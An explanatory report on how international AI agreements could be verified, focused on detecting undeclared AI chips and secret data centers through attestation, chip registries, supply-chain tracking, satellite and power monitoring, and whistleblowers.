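# Undeclared AI chips and secret data centers: can verification of AI agreements find them?

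## What hardware attestation proves and what it cannot see

Hardware attestation is a chip security feature that lets someone remotely check which chip they are dealing with and what software it has loaded. Chip makers sell it mainly to customers who run sensitive work on rented machines, and researchers have since proposed using it to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). It covers only chips that the verifier already knows about. A state could leave other chips, or whole data centers, out of its declarations. Finding this undeclared computing power, which some papers call "dark compute", requires other methods.

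### Why an agreement would regulate chips

The relevant chips are AI accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the term for processors such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs) that developers use to build and run machine learning models. To train the largest models, developers link many thousands of these chips into a cluster and run it for months.

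Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators look to chips before data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer through export controls and licenses. Arithmetic operations can be counted, which gives a rough measure of how capable a model may be. The European Union's AI Act already uses such counts, which developers report themselves, and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. International proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

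### Units

FLOP measures the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s running at that peak rate would pass the EU threshold in about twelve days, though real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, fifty times the threshold.

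Because accelerators differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses 16-bit operations instead. The choice seldom matters much, because chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which leaves their ratio to the H100 about the same. Both conversions rely on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

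Power is the other unit that matters, because a hidden data center cannot avoid using electricity and giving off heat. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Parshall estimates about 1 kilowatt per chip in normal use once the server's processors, memory and fans are included, and about 1.6 kilowatts at the electricity meter once cooling is added. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the rounder figure found in most of this literature, roughly 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) starts from the server's maximum rating and gets about 130 MW for 100,000. The rule of thumb is therefore somewhat low for a whole site with older chips, but high for newer ones, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. The individual AI data centers that Epoch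 AI tracks range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW.

### How attestation works

Attestation rests on digital signatures. A private key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign messages; anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on an H100, partly by intercepting traffic between the chip and its drivers, because Nvidia leaves many details unpublished. The sequence is roughly this:

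1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the chip, part of a chain that leads up to the company's own root certificate.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It then combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key.
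3. The verifier collects the certificates and checks them up to a copy of the root certificate that it keeps itself. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier asks for a report. In the exchange that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the report has to contain a number chosen for this one occasion, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The H100's report holds 64 records, with hashes (short digital fingerprints) of pieces of firmware and settings, and the chip signs it with the attestation key.
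5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

A successful check proves that a genuine Nvidia chip is running known firmware. Gu and colleagues could protect only one GPU at a time on their test machine, which is a serious limit for training runs that use thousands. Nvidia's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between several GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

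An AI agreement would need more from the chip than this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips also sign certificates of their work, recording which code and data produced a given model. Nvidia's scheme also does not establish where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Ansari reviews one proposal for checking location, which is to time the chip's signed replies to servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

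Today's hardware attestation probably would not hold against a government. The commercial product's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its circuits, and a state that owns the chips would have as much access and time as it wanted. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds that the scheme depends on trust in the supply chain, and that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist interference from foreign governments or the vendors' own. Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and what a treaty would require is substantial but narrowing.

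### The chips that never receive a challenge

Suppose engineers closed the gap completely. A state owns 100,000 H100s and declares 95,000 of them. The verifier challenges every declared chip and receives a valid report from each, and every chip is in its stated place. The verifier does not challenge the other 5,000 because it does not know they exist.

If a state owns 100,000 chips but declares only 95,000, the verifier receives the same 95,000 reports as it would if the state owned no others. The reports therefore cannot reveal the undeclared chips, however strong the cryptography. Random checks cannot find them either, because the verifier draws the sample from the declared list. Even 5,000 chips are enough to matter, because at their peak rate they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in under four weeks, on roughly 5 MW.

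Attestation helps account for missing chips once the verifier has a total from another source. If the manufacturer's records show that 100,000 H100s went to the state, the verifier can use the chips' unique keys to confirm 95,000 and find that 5,000 are unaccounted for. The keys also prevent the state from counting one chip twice. But this count of missing chips is only as reliable as the delivery records, and it does not show whether the 5,000 are running in a hidden data center, broken, or resold.

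One on-chip design would act on undeclared chips directly. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips, which would block prohibited work. In one version, a chip slows down unless it periodically receives a new license, so a chip outside the system would soon become useless. They consider this a partial answer, because somebody must still find the factories to ensure that every new chip has the lock, and perhaps also find the older clusters that lack it. The lock must also withstand tampering by the chip's owner, which remains a major technical problem. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips in use had them.

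### Correctness, completeness and the four subgoals

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The state in the example has made a correct but incomplete declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, historically began by checking that a state's initial report was correct. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy. According to an article in the IAEA's bulletin, the agency cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely.

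Parshall applies both terms to AI. Completeness means that the verifier has accounted for every GPU that could train a model, and correctness means that the known chips do what their owners declared. Baker and colleagues also count a secret training run on a declared cluster as a failure of completeness, because the owner has omitted it. Their framework, adapted from one the IAEA uses, separates such runs from unaccounted-for GPUs by dividing verification into four subgoals.

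| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | How the state in the example might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work took place as declared | It names one set of training data and uses another |
| 1B | Declared work obeys the rules | It openly declares a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2A | Declared clusters do no large undeclared work | It runs a secret job on some of the 95,000 chips |
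| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | It keeps the 5,000 chips off the list |

Certificates signed by the chips could in principle serve the first three subgoals. Undeclared compute falls under Subgoal 2B, which covers hidden data centers, unlisted clusters inside known data centers, and chips spread across many sites under one controller. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips, so the 5,000 chips qualify.

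Baker and colleagues argue that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational violator picks the breach least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of breaches of 1A, 1B and 2A but only 20 percent of breaches of 2B, the state would breach 2B by hiding chips, and the regime's real detection rate would be about 20 percent. The rule is approximate because secret sites may cost more than the other breaches, and a violator could also spread small breaches over several subgoals.

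Koopmanschap and Barten reached a similar view by sorting the measures in eight published proposals. They found more attention to controlling known facilities than to finding hidden ones. If the search for hidden sites fails, they write, the regime monitors only the compute that parties choose to show. They do not ask researchers to concentrate on the search, because progress there may be harder.

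### The opponent and the four routes

Baker and colleagues looked for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a breach. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes a government acting together with all its domestic companies, with some of the best hacking abilities in the world. This opponent's one weakness is that it wants to stay undetected. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. A verifier can therefore combine several imperfect checks. Five independent checks, each with a 30 percent chance of finding a site, would together find it 83 percent of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because the same secrecy can weaken several checks at once.

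Such a state could obtain undeclared compute in four ways. The first is to withhold chips it already owns when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the regime through declarations then, so the verifier would have to check them against records from years when nobody was tracking chips for this purpose.

A country that has joined the agreement could divert new chips between the factory and a registered data center. It could also get them from an unmonitored factory, either a secret one or one in a country that has not joined. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the plants are so large and complex. They note that if the parties could track all new production, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement.

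Finally, a state could hide chips of any origin by spreading them over many small sites and using them together. A draft agreement from MIRI would not require registration of clusters of up to 16 H100e that also stay under a memory limit. At that size, the 5,000 chips in the example would fill 313 sites, each drawing about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American households.

Ordinary training would not work across such sites, because the machines exchange updates at every step and need very fast links. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model and works through many steps alone before swapping updates with the others. Parshall, using a simulator, found that the extra computing this requires is trivial in most configurations but significant when there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. Because every site must hold the whole model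 in memory, a state using small sites must train a smaller model for longer, which takes more computing to reach the same performance.

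## How the published designs propose to find undeclared compute

A verifier can search for undeclared compute by following AI chips from the factory, by looking for the buildings that hold them, or by getting information from people who know where they are. The designs that researchers published from 2023 to 2026 combine these approaches in different proportions. Most rely more on chip records than on searching for buildings. The researchers also concede that chips sold before an agreement would be hard to trace.

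### Ten methods and their weaknesses

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers, and a way to evade each. It groups the methods by the cooperation the verifier needs. A state can use some of them, known in arms control as national technical means, without permission from the state it suspects. Others require the suspected state to admit inspectors, or require chip-making countries to agree on what they build into their chips.

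| Method | Cooperation needed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing (satellite and aerial images) | None | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
| Whistleblowers | None | Small or secretive organizations |
| Energy monitoring | None | Disguised power use |
| Customs data | None | Domestic chip production, older chips |
| Financial intelligence | None | Shell companies |
| Data center inspections | Access for inspectors | Concealed hardware, falsified logs |
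| Chip factory inspections | Access for inspectors | Concealed production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | Access for inspectors | Concealed code, unregistered developers |
| Chip location tracking | Rules on chip design | Altered chips, false locations |
| Reports sent by the chips | Rules on chip design | Altered firmware, distributed training |

A verifier could use customs data to check whether a region had imported far more GPUs than its declared facilities needed, which would be reason to suspect an undeclared one. It could make a similar comparison with energy data, by estimating a site's computing power from the electricity that reaches it. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but unproven in practice, and they expect detailed consumption data to be hard to get. They are more hopeful about infrared images, because heat from large numbers of GPUs is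 difficult to mask.

They concede that "no single method is foolproof". National technical means in particular may fail if a state makes a determined effort to hide its compute or spreads it over several smaller sites. They therefore propose combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. For example, satellite images may miss an underground data center, but its electricity use may look suspicious. Factory inspections can reveal domestic chips that don't appear in customs data because they never crossed a border.

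Older chips could weaken several of these methods. Wasil and colleagues list using them as a way to evade customs monitoring, and location tracking would miss them because it would cover only newly made chips. Wasil and colleagues give no detection rates, but they recommend exercises in which researchers play the violator and look for ways to evade each method. These exercises would be a first step toward estimating how often the methods work in combination.

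### Why track chips instead of data centers

The earliest of these designs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), already used chip records to deal with undeclared compute. It proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would check a random sample of an owner's chips to see whether the saved weights came from a training run the owner had disclosed. The sample is of little use unless inspectors know how many chips the owner has, so chip-producing countries would monitor the supply chain to stop anyone from secretly buying more chips and underreporting their total.

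*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contains the most explicit argument for tracking chips instead of data centers. It begins with the problem of distributed training. Suppose a prohibited training run needs 100,000 H100s. If the state had to keep the chips in one place, the verifier would be looking for one very large site, which Scher and Thiergart think it would probably find. With distributed training, the state might split the chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, their illustrative figure, a government set on breaking the agreement could afford it.

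Each of the 20 sites would need about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is too little for electricity data to be useful for finding secret sites, and they note that about 500 existing data centers have a capacity above 10 MW. AI chips are also not physically distinctive, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise the difference in cooling equipment. They conclude that a state could probably hide each cluster of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". Chip tracking targets that condition, because if no chips go missing, the verifier does not need to find a hidden building.

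Their other arguments concern cost and intrusion. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power use was outside AI. Under a rule covering every medium-sized data center, inspectors would therefore enter many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, compared with tens of thousands of data centers.

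Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction. They think searching for data centers may work if the agreement covers only very large ones, such as those with more than 50,000 AI chips. Otherwise, they expect the search to help but consider it "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime".

One version of Scher and Thiergart's proposal needs no new technology. Countries would report which data centers house AI chips and keep a register of owners and locations. Inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was present, and cameras would monitor for any being removed. The main obstacle is political, since countries would have to give foreign inspectors regular or continuous access. A version that used the chips themselves to verify their location would need less access, but Scher and Thiergart expected it to take at least two years to develop.

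### How six layers of verification cover hidden sites

Baker and colleagues also rely on following the chips, though their design has many more parts. They propose six layers of verification, each of which should be able to detect every kind of breach without help from the others:

- security features in the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
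- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

The first three layers, which are technical, mainly check chips that the verifier already knows about, so Baker and colleagues add a separate mechanism to each to cover hidden sites. In the on-chip layer, that mechanism is the lock described earlier, which stops a chip from running prohibited work. One of the off-chip layers would put a similar lock on the whole server, inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

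The remaining technical layer depends on chain of custody. The verifier would check the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until they are destroyed, and could exempt people who own only a few. Random checks can work because the verifier draws the sample from everything the factory made, including any chips the state has diverted. If 5,000 of 100,000 chips were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The state would then have to explain where that chip was.

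For hidden sites, the three technical layers are less independent than they look. Locks and chain of custody both require the verifier to find every relevant factory and to deal with chips that left the factory before the system began. If the verifier missed a factory, all three layers would miss its chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this dependence only for the locks.

They also expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Chain of custody is a partial exception, since they describe it as less technically demanding than the other mechanisms. The layers that rely on people are the ones that could be ready if countries wanted an agreement soon.

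### Chips that companies sold before the agreement

Tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Shavit conceded in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs. He wrote that these chips "may not be retrofittable nor even locatable by governments". Scher and Thiergart put the number in the millions and knew of no central record of them. They expected registration to be difficult at first, but thought laws, political will and the small number of chip makers could help locate a significant fraction. Baker and colleagues say only that "perhaps many" older chips could have their owners and locations confirmed retroactively.

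Shavit concludes that the chips nobody can find set a lower limit on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect. If inspectors could not account for 10,000 H100s, for example, they could not rule out a secret three-month run of up to about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is what those chips could perform at their peak rate. He expected the problem to shrink gradually as newer, faster chips made the old ones matter less.

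Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) disagree with this view of old chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their paper contains the MIRI draft agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to prevent AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden cluster can do just as much computing after the rest of the world has built larger ones.

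It may even become more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

Whether old chips lose importance over time depends on the agreement's goal. Baker and colleagues think preventing a given capability indefinitely is probably unviable. They want verification to cover work at or near the frontier, so that countries can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before these spread. Under that goal, old chips lose importance because a violator would need more and more of them to keep up with the frontier. The MIRI draft is meant to hold capabilities below a fixed level, possibly for decades, so old chips remain a threat. It would also restrict research on more efficient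 algorithms, because such algorithms would make small hidden clusters more dangerous each year.

### A schedule for registering existing chips

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how countries might find existing chips and bring them into monitored facilities. First, each government must find all the clusters on its own territory, including those whose private owners fail to report them. This may be a large task, but the government has police powers and is much stronger than the owners. Other governments must then satisfy themselves that it has not hidden any clusters of its own, so their opponent is a government rather than a private owner.

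Owners would have to report every cluster above the 16-H100e limit, and authorities would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect these records to help find even secret government projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors could check a sample of the sales data without seeing all of it.

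The deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would take to break the training limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 1.2 days, so it must come under monitoring on the first day. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would take 12 days and has a deadline of Day 10, while one of 100 H100e would take 117 days and has a deadline of Day 100. For 16 H100e, the time and the deadline are both about two years. The paper fits a statistical distribution to data on AI supercomputers and concludes that starting with the largest clusters would secure most chips quickly, even though most clusters would come later.

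The timetable treats each cluster separately, but ten hidden clusters of 1,000 H100e each could train a model together and reach the limit in just over a day if they lost little efficiency. The deadlines therefore protect less well against a state that has prepared for distributed training.

After the first two years, foreign verification would mainly be continued intelligence gathering aimed at secret state projects. Scher and colleagues list such projects among the ways the agreement might fail, and say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent them. They add that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement.

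### What the search for facilities adds

The MIRI draft gives facility detection a larger role than Scher and Thiergart's earlier report does, although Aaron Scher is a lead author of both. The MIRI draft rates satellite images and electricity data as "very useful" for foreign verification of clusters with at least 10,000 H100e. Inspectors would visit any site with unusually high power use, and might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. For clusters of 1,000 H100e, the draft rates satellite images as only "somewhat useful" and gives electricity data no rating.

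A cluster of 5,000 chips falls between these two sizes, so the documents do not directly contradict each other. Scher and Thiergart's argument is strongest for future production, where a few factories supply everyone, while the MIRI draft immediately has to cover millions of chips those factories have already made. The ratings are judgments based on general reasoning, and the appendix reports no detection tests.

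Wasil and colleagues also emphasize remote sensing, which they include in what they call a valuable starting point. Countries have long used such methods to check compliance with other agreements, and can do so without the suspected country's consent.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images among 15 supplementary mechanisms rather than in their six layers. A mechanism is supplementary if it cannot complete any of their four subgoals, or if a state could clearly get around it even when the verifier used it well. They point out that satellite images and inspections of suspect sites would not work well against underwater data centers and other well-hidden facilities. Training spread over many smaller clusters would also be hard to detect this way, but they think chain of custody and whistleblower programs could still work in that case.

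They think a supplementary method can still make concealment harder. A state that wants to avoid detection by satellites might have to hire a company with rare expertise, or at least involve more people than an ordinary building project would. That would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to learn about the site.

Searching for buildings could also help find existing chips, for which tracking is least reliable, as long as the clusters are large enough to notice. A satellite can photograph a data center regardless of how old its chips are or whether anyone kept the invoices.

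### Disagreement about human sources

Baker and colleagues count all three personnel-based methods as full layers but rate the effectiveness of each as unclear. Whistleblower programs depend on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews depend on whether those people can lie without detection. Intelligence activities are more adversarial, and countries without strong intelligence agencies would find the results harder to check. A state could limit a secret project to a small group of vetted people and keep them under surveillance. AI may also reduce how many people the project needs.

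Baker and colleagues could think of a plausible defense against every way they identified to get around whistleblower programs, but they could not do so for satellite images. This is what distinguishes these layers from satellite images, since no one has shown that the layers work better.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, rating whistleblowers as very useful for foreign verification at every cluster size from 16 to 100,000 H100e. They argue that even a secret project split into parts would involve many people, and that some insiders would want to report a breach, because countries would probably sign such an agreement only when concern about AI was widespread. They rate interviews and human intelligence as only somewhat useful to foreign verifiers. For a government searching its own territory, the ratings are nearly reversed, presumably because it can question whomever it likes.

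Neither side has evidence from an AI agreement, because there has never been one. The optimistic argument also depends on insiders sharing the public's concern about AI, which may not be true of people a government has chosen for their loyalty.

### Measures in eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals, including all those above except Shavit's. They start from the principle that anyone with enough computing power to break the agreement must be under a control regime. This gives three tasks: prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring all new chips into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that remain hidden. They then list the kinds of measures for each task and mark which proposals include them.

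| Task | Kinds of measure | Times a proposal includes one | Share of possible marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control monitored chips | 15 | 56 | 47% |
| Track new chips | 11 | 34 | 39% |
| Find hidden chips | 8 | 30 | 47% |

Nearly half of the 120 marks concern chips that are already monitored and a quarter concern hidden ones, which supports Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that the search for hidden capacity receives less attention. But the last column shows that, on average, the proposals include the same share of the available measures for finding hidden chips as for controlling monitored ones. They contain fewer search measures partly because Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish fewer kinds. The classification also affects the counts, since challenge inspections are listed under the control of monitored chips, although inspectors could also use them to check a suspected secret site.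 The number of measures is also a poor guide to how much work has gone into each.

The proposals differ widely in which of the eight kinds of search measure they include. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* include none. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, includes satellite images, aerial images and power monitoring but no human sources. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at Oxford based on pessimistic assumptions, includes five: those three, whistleblower protections, and human intelligence with interviews. For new chips, it adds factory inspections, production tracking and a register of their locations.

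Three of these proposals would regulate even clusters so small that satellites would probably miss them. *Keep the Future Human* would require licenses for clusters of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s or more, which is about 1,000 H100s at their peak rate. *A Narrow Path* would require them starting at a tenth of that, and the MIRI limit is lower still. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most facilities of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, but to do much worse with smaller ones.

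### Why the search for hidden chips may fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how each task changes as dangerous training requires less computing power. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive because more owners could break the rules, but inspectors can still check each chip and, as a last resort, cut power to the whole facility. New chips also remain manageable for now because a handful of companies make the essential parts, and the parties could halt any production they couldn't track.

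The verifier has no such fallback for hidden chips, because it cannot switch off a facility it has not found. A smaller site employs fewer people, leaves fewer documents and looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings that resemble it. Secret chip factories might eventually become feasible too, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to detect than the hidden clusters that would matter at that time.

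Their ranking depends on generous assumptions about the other two tasks. They assume that countries have successfully put the necessary controls in place, and they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they admit could cause trouble sooner than any technical limit. They also do not examine how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. If either country allowed chips to be diverted from its own supply chain, the tracking of new chips could fail first, which would make hidden sites harder to find.

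The limit of about 10,000 H100e is also uncertain. It rests on a single study that used public images, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Active concealment would make detection harder, but Koopmanschap and Barten say they have not investigated it enough to judge how much a state could hide.

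The following table compares the main designs.

| Design | Main way to find undeclared compute | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Supply-chain monitoring that gives inspectors the total number of chips | Governments may be unable to locate older chips, which limits the size of run that inspectors can detect |
| Wasil and colleagues | A combination of ten methods | No single method is foolproof, and concealment weakens those that need no cooperation |
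| Scher and Thiergart | A chip register, inspections and supply-chain tracking | Registering existing chips may be quite difficult, and lost or stolen chips would be hard to find |
| Baker and colleagues | Chain of custody, locked hardware and human sources | The technical layers need more research, and the effectiveness of human sources is unclear |
| Scher and colleagues | Mandatory reports checked against sales records, with inspections, images and whistleblowers | It is hard to predict whether the measures would stop a covert state project |

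## Tracking new chips from the factory to the data center

A verifier that wants a complete count of new AI chips must track them from the factory until they are running in a declared data center. Counting is easier during the early steps of production because only a handful of companies can carry them out. Later steps involve more firms and more places, and by then each chip is portable and worth about $30,000.

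### From lithography machine to data center

Making chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A chip factory, or fab, builds dozens of copies of a processor, called dies, on each wafer, and another plant cuts them apart. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

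An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed it data quickly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. An advanced packaging plant joins the dies and memory stacks into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and no competitor offers similar scale or yield. Server makers mount the finished chips, often eight to a machine, and ship the servers to data centers.

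| Step | Who controls it | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for EUV | Machines sold and their locations |
| Wafer fabrication | Mostly TSMC | Wafers started, wafers finished, dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms | Stacks made and delivered |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Dies and stacks received, finished chips |
| Server assembly | A larger group of firms | Chips received and servers shipped |
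| Shipment | Many carriers and distributors | Serial numbers at departure and arrival |
| Installation | Data center operators | Serial numbers in the racks |

Counts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging would be more informative than counts of logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Most advanced logic wafers become phone processors and other products, so a modest number of undeclared AI wafers would be a small part of the total. Undeclared HBM or CoWoS packaging would be harder to pass off as meant for other products, because AI chips use nearly all of both.

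### A register of chips and owners

The *Building the Pause Button* proposal, published as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), would give every high-performance chip a cryptographic identifier when it is made. A central registry would record the chip's owner, location, transfers and declared use. Customs officers could check shipments against the registry and seize unregistered chips. Software could also flag a chip registered by one laboratory but reporting activity from another region.

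Tracking has to begin before a chip has an identifier, because a state could divert wafers or loose dies. Shavit proposes that the verifier track wafers and then dies as they move between plants. If any disappeared, the most recent holder would be responsible. Once the finished chip reached its buyer, a directory would link its identifier to the buyer, who would have to report any resale or damage.

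The MIRI draft agreement would require each country to update its register at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, a country would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so that a state couldn't write off good chips as scrap.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of AI chips' owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues are also optimistic, but they point out that much of the system would have to be automatic because manufacturers make millions of these chips a year and they are easy to carry. They warn that a registry without regular, credible checks could become merely symbolic. Smugglers have already gotten around the record-keeping that export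 controls require.

### What inspectors would do at the factories

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier paper by the six-layer design's lead author, explains how inspectors could check such a registry. It goes through the ways a state could get chips to an undeclared site and matches each with methods from nuclear inspections.

A factory might report fewer chips than it made. To detect this, inspectors would measure production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, look for purchases of materials that the declared output did not explain, and monitor the exits for undeclared shipments. A factory might instead hide extra machines, so inspectors would compare the building with its declared design and look for secret rooms. Cameras would cover chips in transit, and random checks at the destination would show whether any had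 disappeared on the way. Inspectors would watch chips being destroyed at disposal sites, or the owner would have to store them until they were obsolete.

Baker counts at least five layers of defense against large numbers of chips being taken to undeclared sites and used there, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. Nobody has tried these methods on AI chips, so his evidence is the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control. The comparison is weakest at the factory exit. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. A person could carry an AI chip out in a bag, so exit checks at a chip factory would have to be much stricter.

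Inspectors would also have to recognize AI chips when they found them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, but they think current AI chips are easy to identify by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors couldn't use this feature to identify dies leaving the fab, because the memory is attached later, at the packaging plant.

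Most of this work would take place in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates any treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Some rules would be easier to check than a full count. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists options including a cap on the number of chips, a rule that factories make only authorized designs, and the closure of particular factories. Satellite images and electricity data could confirm a closure, because inspectors would be looking for any production at all instead of a small discrepancy in a large output.

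### How uncertain yields hide chips

Some dies on every wafer are defective. The share that work is called the yield, and uncertainty about it limits how precisely inspectors can calculate a factory's output of working chips from the number of wafers it processes.

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies each, or 600,000 dies in all. Inspectors count the wafers correctly and estimate the yield at 65 percent, give or take five percentage points.

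| True yield | Working dies | Hidden if the factory reports 390,000 | Hidden if the factory reports 360,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 360,000 | None | None |
| 65% | 390,000 | None | 30,000 |
| 70% | 420,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |

If the factory reports 390,000 working dies, exactly the inspectors' best estimate, it could still have hidden another 30,000. If it reports 360,000, which is also within their margin of error, it could have hidden 60,000. Even 30,000 is six times the 5,000 undeclared chips in the earlier example. To rule out 5,000 hidden dies, inspectors would need to know the yield to within about 0.8 percentage points.

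Counts from the other steps would narrow the gap. An H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so 30,000 similar chips would need 150,000 stacks, as well as time on a packaging line. Inspectors could compare the number of stacks that memory makers delivered with the number of finished chips. Memory and packaging yields are also uncertain, but the state would have to hide matching quantities at several companies in different countries. The comparison would be much less useful if one government controlled the whole supply chain or had stockpiled memory in advance.

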